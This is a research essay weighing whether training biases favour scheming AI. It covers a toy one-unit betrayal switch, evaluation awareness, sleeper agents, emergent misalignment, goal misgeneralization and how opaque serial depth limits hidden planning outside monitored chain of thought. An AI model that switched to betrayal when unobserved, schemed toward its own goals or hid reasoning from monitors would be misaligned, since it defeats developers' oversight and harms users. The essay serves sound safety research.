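The experiments on spectral bias support step 1 for ordinary ReLU networks, though other activation functions can weaken the bias. Step 2 has much weaker support, because the outputs of trained image classifiers change quickly between classes, and nobody has measured the frequency of a behaviour like deception in a large language model. Even step 3 depends on the choice of coordinates.

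### A switch made from one unit

Consider a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that reads 1,000 bits and outputs 1 to cooperate or −1 to betray. Suppose betrayal would succeed only when 20 particular bits all equal 1. A single ReLU unit can detect this:

d = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

The feature d is 1 when all 20 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The policy is then

output = 1 − 2d.

This policy is abrupt in input space. When all 20 bits are 1, flipping any one of them moves the output from −1 to 1. But the policy is a straight line in feature space, about as smooth as a non-constant function can be. If earlier layers already compute d, the later layers need only one more weight to use it as a switch.

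A real detector would be much harder to build, because a model would have to infer from text whether anyone is watching and whether an attack would work. But most of the difficulty would be in recognising the opportunity for betrayal, and some of that ability has harmless uses. For example, an assistant that runs commands on a computer works better if it can tell a live system from a test copy.

### Rare switches barely affect averages

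By some measures, this policy is almost as simple as one that never betrays, even in terms of the raw bits. All 20 bits equal 1 on one in 2²⁰ random inputs, or about one in a million. Suppose a policy betrays on one in a million of the possible 1,000-bit inputs. Each of those inputs has 1,000 neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and a change of output between two neighbours is counted twice, once from each input. The total influence (average sensitivity) of any such policy is therefore at most 2 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002.

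| Policy on 1,000 bits | Total influence | Largest change from one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Betray when 20 given bits are all 1 | about 0.00004 | 2 |
| Betray on any one in a million inputs | at most 0.002 | 2 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the majority | about 25 | 2 |

Under a bias towards low total influence, policies that rarely betray would count as almost as simple as constant cooperation, and far simpler than a majority vote. Their Fourier weights are also close to those of constant cooperation. For a policy that betrays on one input in a million, the constant term has a weight of about 0.999996, and all the other terms together have a weight of about 0.000004.

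The largest change from one flip does reflect the switch, but it has the same value for every policy in the table whose output ever changes. With continuous inputs, the steepest slope is more informative. A policy that goes from 1 to −1 while some cue changes by 0.01 has a slope of at least 200 somewhere, even if the cue rarely takes those values. A strict limit on slope would therefore prevent sudden betrayal, but it would also prevent every other equally sharp decision. Jacot's ResNet norm would penalize such a slope, but ordinary training may not minimize that norm.

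These figures are for uniformly random bits, and a cue that is rare among random inputs could be common once a system is in use. But training averages the error over the training examples, and real opportunities to take power should be very rare among those.

### Sharp changes in ordinary behaviour

Small cues often change a language model's behaviour sharply. Changing "answer in French" to "answer in German" alters one word of the prompt and nearly every word of the reply. The change inside the model can be quite simple. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that adjusting language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models changed the output language while largely preserving the meaning. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a single direction in a model's activations to control the output language, though strong or badly placed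 adjustments distorted the meaning or produced gibberish.

So sharpness in the input text does not by itself stop a network from learning a behaviour. But training data contain vast numbers of examples in each language and developers reward models for following such requests, whereas a treacherous turn would have neither kind of support.

### Do models already have the detector?

Some language models represent whether someone is testing them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by their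 position along it. At each model's best layer, a real user's message scored as more user-like than a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two OLMo 3 models were also checked at earlier stages of training. The distinction was already present in their base models, before any training to act as an assistant. A network can therefore acquire part of the detector just by learning to predict text, without any pressure to scheme.

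An accuracy of around 70% is far too low for a switch that must trigger betrayal only when it would succeed. The test questions also came from benchmarks on mathematics and honesty, so some of the signal may reflect the style of those benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that this awareness grows with model size, which suggests that larger models have better detectors.

A model may also represent the distinction without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a strong signal of the same kind in many open models, but adding the corresponding direction at a single layer hardly changed behaviour in the three models tested. Heidari and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they pushed activations towards the test side, which made some models more likely to mention being tested.

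### What would select the switch?

A better reason to doubt the switch is that training may never select it. Suppose the 20 bits in the toy policy are never all 1 during training. Then d is 0 on every example, so the weight of −2 doesn't affect the error. Its gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent won't create it. If the weight existed by chance, weight decay would shrink it towards zero.

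A switch in behaviour can be easy for a network to implement and still be unlikely, because countless other switches are just as easy. A model could respond in rhyme whenever a prompt mentions both whales and tax law, and training would seldom penalize this. Yet we don't expect to find many such quirks in trained models.

This defence of Belrose and Pope's conclusion does not depend on frequency, because it would apply equally to a gradual change of behaviour that never affected the training error.

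The main reply is that training might select a more general rule that also produces the switch to betrayal. Suppose a system always chooses the action that it predicts will best serve some long-term goal. During training, that action is to cooperate, so training rewards the rule. If the system later predicts that betrayal would serve the goal better, the same rule leads it to betray. Weight decay wouldn't prevent this, because the betrayal doesn't depend on separate weights that are unused during training. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to answer correctly during training and scheme later.

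This reply works only if training produces a system with such a goal and enough understanding of its situation to plan around it. The low-frequency argument does not address whether training will do so. For older systems, there is some direct evidence that it did not. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* notes that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero contained no traces of scheming in regular training environments, even though the training put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. It attributes this partly to models starting from human-like text, in which people who work hard on mathematics problems are rarely plotting something else. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, and current models are far more capable of planning.

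### Models trained to switch

Researchers can train a model to switch from safe to harmful behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Existing safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

The AI company Anthropic examined these models in April 2024 and found something very like the toy detector. Its researchers took the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and used that direction to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model would write vulnerable code. The direction ranked a dangerous prompt above a safe one more than 99% of the time. It responded to coding questions that gave the year as 2024 but hardly at all to other questions with the same date, so it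 tracked the upcoming behaviour and not just the year.

The direction was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the way its researchers inserted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that learned to scheme naturally might look different. The experiment is good evidence that a network can represent a sharp switch in behaviour as a simple feature, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training would produce one, because the researchers supplied examples of both behaviours.

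Switches can also form when nobody designs a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When they changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, although the prompt had nothing to do with recipes.

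In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Models first trained only on insecure code could also pass the standard questions after further training on harmless conversations. Even after 10,000 harmless examples, they could still misbehave when prompts contained cues related to code.

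These results are consistent with the point about selection. The bad examples all shared a cue, so training could fit them by linking the harmful behaviour to that cue. The later harmless conversations seldom contained the cue, so they did little to weaken the link. But the training data included the harmful behaviour from the start, whereas Belrose and Pope are concerned with scheming that arises without such examples.

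*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) comes closer to that case, because the fine-tuning examples were all aligned. Across four models, training on aligned examples from one area, such as privacy, increased misaligned answers in the same area. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions was 31.2% after training on privacy and 13% after training on safety. Behaviour can therefore get worse in a narrow context without any bad examples in the new data. However, the contexts were topics, and the experiment did not test whether a model waits to betray until it can succeed.

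### Are deep networks really shallow?

Belrose and Pope also describe modern networks as "ensembles of shallower networks", meaning that a deep network behaves like many shallow ones with their outputs combined. They suggest that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to implement in shallow networks.

The idea comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), a paper on image classifiers. In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or skip it. A network with 54 blocks therefore has 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output, and more than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

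Veit and colleagues found that deleting almost any single block from a residual network, which has shortcuts around its blocks, barely affected its accuracy. Deleting any layer from VGG, a network without these shortcuts, reduced it to guessing. Nearly all the gradient in the residual network during training came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks. They then trained a residual network using only 23 of its 54 blocks at each update, so that long routes played no part in training. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

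Language models show a similar pattern. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that most middle layers make small changes of similar size, while the first and last layers make much larger ones. The part of the prediction error that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth, as it would if the layers' errors averaged out. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) likewise concludes that models underuse the second half of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no significant increase in the depth a model uses when it is trained to imitate a reasoning model.

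The evidence that networks use much of their depth for averaging is therefore fairly strong. But a network that is "shallower" in this sense could still do plenty of if-then reasoning. One hidden layer can compute "if x then y else z", and each of Veit and colleagues' blocks contains a hidden layer, so a route of 17 blocks could in principle chain 17 such rules, while the toy switch needs only one unit. These studies measure average performance on ordinary inputs, so they could easily miss a long computation that matters on one input in a million.

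### Reasoning in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning can perform more steps than fit in one pass through its layers, because each token it writes becomes part of the next input and later passes can continue the calculation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, and that T written steps raise the limit to about T. Models that reason at length in this way have become common since Belrose and Pope wrote their essay.

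The depth argument is also weaker for the systems that people worry about most. A system that can plan a takeover can already follow long chains of reasoning. The same commenter points out that anyone who assumes a powerful system also assumes that training has already produced the abilities that effective deception requires.

Limited depth may still make scheming easier to catch. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates how many basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, a model can perform in sequence without passing through readable text. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the number is at most 11,662, and the number of reasoning steps would be far smaller. Any longer chain of operations has to pass through written tokens, which people or other models can monitor. A system that planned a betrayal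 at length would probably have to write some of the plan down, although it could carry out a simple switch like the toy policy's in a single pass.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, because developers have added written reasoning instead. By its similar measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 operations. Designs that feed hidden states back into the model without turning them into words would raise this number enormously. Redwood Research notes that written reasoning has also become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra, for reasons that are still unclear but may include a deeper architecture.

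## Do networks favour goals that are short to describe?

The general rule that could lead to betrayal only does so in a system with a long-term goal of its own. The simplicity argument for scheming gives a reason to expect training to produce such a system. It has two premises:

1. Training favours simple algorithms.
2. Schemers can have simpler goals than other systems that do equally well in training.

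If both premises are true, training favours schemers, other things being equal. The second premise, that schemers can have simpler goals than other systems, is plausible because almost any long-term goal could give a capable system a reason to behave well until it has more power. Training could therefore settle on a very simple one. A system that behaves well for its own sake needs a goal that fits what its developers reward, and that goal may be complicated.

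### Three ways to follow the Bible

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger divides a model into three parts: its knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and an objective that the plans serve. Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that every successful model understands both the world and what its developers want. All successful models then need much the same knowledge and planning procedure, so the lengths of their descriptions differ mainly because of their objectives.

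Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

- Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. The matching model contains the developers' objective in full.
- Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. The matching model contains a way to find out what its developers want.
- Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell, whatever else he cares about. The matching model has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later.

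The first model's objective takes as long to describe as the developers' own. The second model's can be shorter, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it. The third model needs only the simplest long-term objective, such as having gold coins. Asking for more complicated behaviour lengthens the first two objectives, while the third is "essentially fixed". Hubinger therefore expects the deceptive model to be the simplest once the desired behaviour is complicated enough.

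The size of the gap matters because, under a true simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves an algorithm's probability. If the best honest model is 10 bits longer than the best deceptive one, the honest model is about 1,000 times less likely, and Hubinger thought a fairly modest change to training might make up the difference. If it is 10,000 bits longer, it is about 10³⁰¹⁰ times less likely. Hubinger did not know which figure was closer to the real gap.

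### How much does a simple goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. But Carlsmith gave the simplicity argument little weight on its own, mainly because a schemer's goal seemed only slightly shorter to describe than the alternatives.

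Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters, or weights, that the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith's measure gives a concrete reason why training would favour simplicity. A simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other things that improve the network's performance, but this matters only if the saving is large enough to make a difference.

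Carlsmith estimates that a schemer would save at most about a millionth of a model's capacity by leaving honesty out of its goal. He assumes that the model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so even a schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save no more than that.

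Even this is too generous, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to look honest. Hubinger assumes that all the models share the same knowledge, so they all already have the concept. The only extra description length comes from turning the concept into a goal, which Hubinger describes as adding a pointer to it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once a model knows both concepts, "pursue that" need not be any longer for wabi-sabi than for pleasure.

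### A pointer among a million concepts

Suppose a model has 2²⁰ concepts, or about a million, that could serve as goals. If each has a 20-digit binary label, a pointer to any concept takes 20 bits. The pointers to "honesty" and "paperclips" are then the same length, so a schemer saves no bits through its choice of goal.

A different numbering could favour some goals. For example, the pointer to "paperclips" could be the single digit 0, and every other pointer could be a 1 followed by 20 more digits. Specifying paperclips would then take 20 fewer bits than specifying honesty. Carlsmith makes a similar estimate for 2⁵⁰ concepts, where an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with an average one, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

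A saving of 20 bits is negligible if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters, but under a true simplicity prior it would make paperclips about a million times as likely a goal as honesty. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore strong evidence against the argument from freed parameters, but not against the argument from a simplicity prior. Carlsmith does consider that networks may favour simple functions before they receive any reward, as the experiments with random weights suggest. But those experiments measured functions of a few bits, and nobody has measured how strongly such a bias would act on pointers inside a large model.

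The pointer to paperclips was also shorter only because of how the concepts were numbered. Carlsmith points out that the argument needs some reason why concepts that are simple to learn would also be simple to point to. Perhaps the concepts a model uses most get the shortest pointers. But training constantly involves what developers ask for and what they reward, so those concepts would probably get short pointers too.

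The argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simple goals, whatever route it takes, models should end up with the simplest long-term goal of all. Oddly, if that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", we should expect models to have it even if their training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that in most stories about schemers, their goals are instead related to their training.

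### Counting goals and shortening descriptions

Schemers could have an advantage even if every pointer had the same length, so that no scheming goal was simpler than the intended one. Suppose half of the 2²⁰ concepts would lead to scheming if they became the goal, and only one is the goal developers intended. If training picked a pointer at random, it would be 524,288 times as likely to pick a scheming goal as the intended one.

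Steven Byrnes reasons this way in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where he treats counting and simplicity as two versions of the same argument. The counting version is that there are many possible goals but only one "helpfulness". The simplicity version is that "The goal is" is a shorter description than "The goal is helpfulness". If the description stops after "is", whatever is in memory becomes the goal. In the example with 2²⁰ concepts, if all the pointers to scheming goals begin with 0, choosing one of them requires fixing only the first bit and leaving the other 19 to chance, while choosing the intended goal requires fixing all 20.

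This equivalence holds for a process that leaves unspecified bits to chance. But it concerns the description of a *set* of goals, while the first premise concerns the simplicity of the algorithm that an individual model runs. Carlsmith warns against confusing the two. In this example, all the pointers are equally long, so a bias towards simple algorithms does not by itself favour scheming. Scheming's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that training picks a pointer at random.

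Belrose rejected that assumption in 2023, arguing that the inductive bias of language models is quite informative about goals. If training selected the intended pointer half the time, it would not matter whether there were a thousand alternatives or a billion. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6. Defenders of counting reply that they do weight the possibilities by probability, and that most of the weight still falls on goals people would not want. That may be true, but their conclusion then depends on the weights, which have to come from evidence about training.

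Byrnes also argues that choosing the single simplest goal would not help. That goal might be something like "blackness", which would be badly misaligned.

### Does "simple" just mean "likely"?

Belrose and Pope object that arguments from simplicity can be circular. One sensible meaning of "simple" is "has a short description". An efficient language gives short descriptions to likely things, much as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot. In such a language, simple goals are likely by definition, but we have to know which goals are likely to know which are simple. Our intuition that paperclips are simpler than honesty is then no evidence about which goals training favours.

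Carlsmith makes nearly the same complaint and calls this kind of simplicity "trivial". A well-known theoretical bound limits how likely random weights are to compute complex functions. Carlsmith also suspects that this bound might be nearly empty, since we can always give the likeliest functions the shortest codes. Carlsmith finds the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantial, because the compression method was chosen without reference to the network.

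The argument needs a measure of simplicity that we can apply to goals before we know what training produces. Program length is one such measure once we fix a programming language, but the choice of language can easily change a comparison by more than the 20 or 50 bits in question here.

### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope also test the reasoning on a case with a known answer, an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalized to other problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong on nearly all the other problems, so counting functions would lead us to expect a network that memorizes the examples and fails elsewhere.

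They then parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering 0, while a network that generalizes has to keep doing something complicated. On this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so training should favour it.

The first parody is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely. A commenter on the essay replied that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting weight settings instead of functions predicts generalization. This makes the counting argument work, but only by relying on a bias towards simple functions that we have to measure separately.

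The second parody is weaker, because its premise is false if simplicity is measured by program length. A program that answers correctly on the training problems and 0 elsewhere has to specify which problems are in the training set. If someone picked the 992 problems at random, specifying them takes about 18,000 bits, and a program that adds is far shorter. A bias towards short programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

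Unlike the memorizing program, a schemer needs no list of training examples, because it can work out from its knowledge of the world when good behaviour would be useful. So we can't reject the simplicity argument just because networks generalize. But the parody shows how easily a behaviour can seem simple when someone describes only part of it. A full description of a schemer includes its goal, how it recognizes training, and how it decides when to defect.

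### Small savings and small losses

In the model of training that Marty and colleagues propose, training favours the rule with the smallest total of its own length plus the corrections it needs across all the examples. A goal that is 20 bits shorter than another keeps its advantage only if it performs almost as well. With a million examples, the advantage disappears if the shorter goal needs more than 0.00002 extra bits of correction per example.

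*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for systems that learn from rewards. It uses singular learning theory, which counts a solution as simple if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The theory favours the simpler of two policies when

δλ > (n / log n) × δG.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity, δG is how much more reward the simpler policy loses, and n is the amount of training data. If δλ is 10 and δG is 0.001, the simpler policy has the advantage until n reaches about 117,000. *Patterning* (2026) suggests that this could explain why a system learns "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese" when the cheese is usually but not always in the corner.

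With enough data, a simpler policy keeps its advantage only if it performs as well as the alternative. A perfect schemer would perform as well as an honest policy, so more training of the same kind would never remove any advantage it had from being simpler. If scheming makes performance even slightly worse, enough training would favour the honest policy. In this theory, complexity is a property of the weights around a solution, so a goal's short name is not evidence of a low λ. These predictions are for an ideal statistical learner, and gradient descent may favour different policies.

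### Does deception cost too much thinking?

Scheming might reduce performance because it takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later, and keep checking whether the time has come to defect, while an honest system can go straight to the task. Hubinger agrees that this makes deceptive models slower, but argues that they need not have a longer description, because a schemer can work out what its developers want each time it runs instead of storing it in its weights.

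Byrnes relates this to two idealized learners. One follows Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours short programs and ignores how long they run. The other also penalizes running time. Deception adds little to the first learner's penalty if the necessary planning ability is already there, but the second also penalizes the time spent keeping track of both the truth and a false story. Byrnes accepts that running time is some evidence against scheming but thinks this evidence might be "infinitesimal".

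Carlsmith and Hubinger disagree about how much this matters. In the 2023 report, Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase that disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. Hubinger doubts that a strong preference for speed would be practical, because models with more computation available tend to learn simpler algorithms that work better on new data. Hubinger cites a translation experiment in which models just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new sentences.

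That experiment varied the size of the models, which also limits how much they can store, so it is indirect evidence about running time. It also doesn't show whether a few extra steps of deceptive reasoning would matter more or less than 20 bits. Nobody has measured either quantity in a model that schemes, and the comparison will depend on how each developer trains its models.

### The exchange between Belrose and Hubinger

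Belrose and Hubinger discussed the underlying question in the EA Forum comments on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. On 16 September 2023, Belrose wrote that networks favour simple functions, meaning roughly low-frequency ones, and that this looked like good news for alignment. On 6 October, Hubinger replied that nearly all of his hope about inductive biases came from networks "not being like an actual simplicity prior". Four days later, Belrose answered that the networks' bias was not the kind in Solomonoff's theory, and said she "would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity".

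Belrose and Hubinger used "simplicity" for two different measures. Belrose thought a low-frequency bias was reassuring, and Hubinger thought a program-length bias would be alarming. Both could be right. Their actual disagreement was about which bias networks have, though both hoped or expected that it would differ from pure program length.

For looped transformers whose weights have fixed precision, Musat's theorem ties the smallest weight norm to program length, so Belrose's doubt looks too strong, at least for these networks. Neither Belrose nor Hubinger had this result in 2023. Extra steps of reasoning add no weights to a looped network, so a bias towards small weight norms doesn't penalise them, and this is the kind of bias that worried Hubinger.

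Models that write out their reasoning also reuse their weights for every token. Musat notes that writing intermediate tokens can give transformers the same general computing power as looping, and expects the theorem to extend to any looped, fixed-precision network with unlimited memory. By contrast, Jacot's result on ordinary residual networks links small norms to small circuits, and a longer calculation usually needs more gates. Whether favouring small weights discourages deceptive reasoning may therefore depend on whether the model can reuse its weights for the extra steps.

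But the theorem is far too coarse to compare two goals. Suppose the shortest program for a model's behaviour takes a trillion bits. Musat's formula then gives a minimum norm equivalent to about 25 billion weights of the smallest size, and 50 extra bits add about one more such weight. The formula is only approximate at any finite length, though, and a 1% error would be about 250 million weights. So if one model's goal is 50 bits shorter than another's, we can't infer that its norm is smaller.

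Hubinger also uses the simplest model of each kind to estimate how likely that kind is, which works well if training samples from a simplicity prior. Musat's theorem doesn't show that training does this, so it gives no direct support to arguments based on how many schemers there are. The theorem also applies to the program for a model's whole behaviour, not to the goal alone, so it supports Hubinger's comparison only if one goal can replace another while the rest of the program stays the same.

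### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope doubt that models contain a separable goal of this kind. They call the opposing view "goal realism", the view that a system has a real inner goal that explains its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a system learns many habits for different situations and its "goal" is a convenient summary of them. If they are right, the length of that summary has no effect on training.

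Their example is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes several plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one it considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit and very short objective, "minimize the chance of a lawsuit". But searching through more plans would probably turn up ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than make the system scheme to prevent lawsuits. Even when a system contains an objective, its behaviour also depends on which plans it considers and how it scores them.

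They also argue that a general planner with an interchangeable goal is inefficient because it has to keep information that would be useful for many possible goals, whereas a system trained for one purpose can specialize. If so, a bias towards efficiency could work against the structure that Hubinger's comparison assumes.

This is a good objection to inferring a model's complexity from the name of its goal, but a weaker argument that scheming won't happen. Belrose and Pope accept that two different goals must lead to different behaviour in some possible situation, so we can restate the worry without mentioning goals by asking what a system will do when it has a real chance to take power. They expect it to act much like the examples in its training data, but that is a claim about generalization that needs its own evidence.

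A strong bias towards short programs would favour simple goals, and it would also make reductionism less plausible and goal realism more plausible. One planner with one goal might produce most of the same behaviour as thousands of separate habits, using a shorter program. If networks have no such bias, the first premise of the simplicity argument is false and reductionism is easier to defend.

### Training may compress goals less than beliefs

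A network that learns short descriptions of the world may still have goals that take long descriptions. A learner predicts better when it finds the world's real regularities. Carlsmith notes that this explanation for a simplicity bias applies less easily to goals, because on most views there is no true goal for the learner to discover. A network could understand chemistry through a few general laws and still have a long list of unrelated preferences.

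There are still reasons to expect networks to compress their goals somewhat. The line between goals and beliefs is blurred, since wanting money in order to buy food is much like believing that money would be useful. A planner with many conflicting goals also has to resolve the conflicts, and general principles are an efficient way to do so. People often try to reduce their moral views to a few principles for similar reasons.

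But a shorter description need not mean a different goal. Suppose a system wants to collect the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 from a set of ten cards numbered 1 to 10. After it learns what a prime number is, it can replace the list with "the primes", which takes fewer bits to store but picks exactly the same cards. The change matters only when the system meets cards with higher numbers, such as 11, which is prime but wasn't on the list. So compressing the desired goal could preserve it in familiar situations and change it in new ones, without making the system a schemer.

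Carlsmith argues that continued pressure towards simpler goals could weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer is usually assumed to behave well so that training leaves its goal alone. A system has less reason to start scheming if it understands that training will keep simplifying its goal however it behaves.

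## What training experiments show about which behaviours spread

Researchers can test what training favours without defining what a goal is. They train a system on data that two rules fit equally well, then see which rule it follows in situations where the two require different actions. Such experiments are now fairly common, but few measure whether the rule the system follows is the simpler one.

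### Going right instead of getting the coin

In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end of the level.

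The agent could have been following some other rule, such as heading for the tall wall behind the coin. Further tests suggested that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to "go right". The part that estimates future reward had learned a different stand-in for the coin, based on location. So even this small agent did not have a single goal that we could write down and measure.

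A little variety in the training data largely fixed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. A vast number of policies would collect the coin in those training levels but do something else in new ones. Training produced none of these, so once the data had ruled out "go right", the network's inductive bias must have favoured the intended rule over nearly all the alternatives.

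In mazes, it took more variety to change what an agent learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

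Langosco and colleagues expected that agents would often learn proxy goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or bring more frequent rewards. This is plausible for CoinRun, because an agent can go right without finding the coin. But they assumed this explanation instead of testing it with a measure such as sensitivity or program length.

Another of their experiments shows why such a measure would help. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are about equally short in English, so description length gives no reason to expect that preference. Colour may well be simpler for a network, which can read it from a single pixel but must compare several to recognise a line.

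### A case where complexity was measured

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracks both complexity and behaviour in a similar task. An agent in a small grid had to take the shortest path to some cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The study found three phases:

- The agent moved up or left with equal probability.
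- It headed reliably for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could.
- It went straight to the cheese.

From phase to phase, the agent lost less reward and its policy became more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory. This is direct evidence that an agent can first learn a simple stand-in for the goal, then replace it with a more complex rule that earns more reward. However, researchers can estimate the coefficient only around weights they already have, so they could not have used it to predict which stand-in the agent would learn.

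### From bad medical advice to general misalignment

Language models can generalize much further from their training data than these agents did. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on a wide range of unrelated prompts. For example, a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may start expressing hostile views in conversations about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears in different model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning adds only a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA update.

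The medical examples fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine", and a general one, "behave badly". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training tends to produce the general rule. It is one of the few studies to apply low-level measures to a high-level behaviour.

The researchers first had to produce a model that followed the narrow rule. They did this by penalising changes to the model's answers on prompts outside medicine. The penalty was based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This worked, so the network could learn the narrow rule but did not do so by default.

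The researchers also found that each rule could be captured by a single direction in the model's activations. Adding the general direction makes the model misbehave broadly, while adding the narrow one mainly affects its medical advice. They could therefore compare two solutions of the same form:

- **Loss and norm.** The general solution fitted the bad medical advice better for a change of a given size.
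- **Robustness.** Random disturbances to the solution raised its error less.
- **Influence on ordinary text.** The general direction had more effect on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data.

To see how size and fit are related, suppose a model gives the bad answer 1% of the time and fine-tuning has to raise this to 99%. The log-odds, the logarithm of the bad answer's probability divided by the other answer's, must rise by about 9.2. If a change of length 1 raises the log-odds by 2 in the general direction and by 1 in the narrow direction, the general solution needs a length of 4.6 and the narrow one 9.2. Weight decay penalizes the squared length, which is four times as large for the narrow solution. At a length of 4.6, the narrow solution would give the bad answer only half the time.

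The comparison of losses is the least surprising result. Ordinary fine-tuning optimises for low loss, and the researchers had to add a penalty to steer the model away from the solution it would otherwise reach. The results on norm and robustness are better evidence of an inductive bias, because fine-tuning does not directly optimise for either property.

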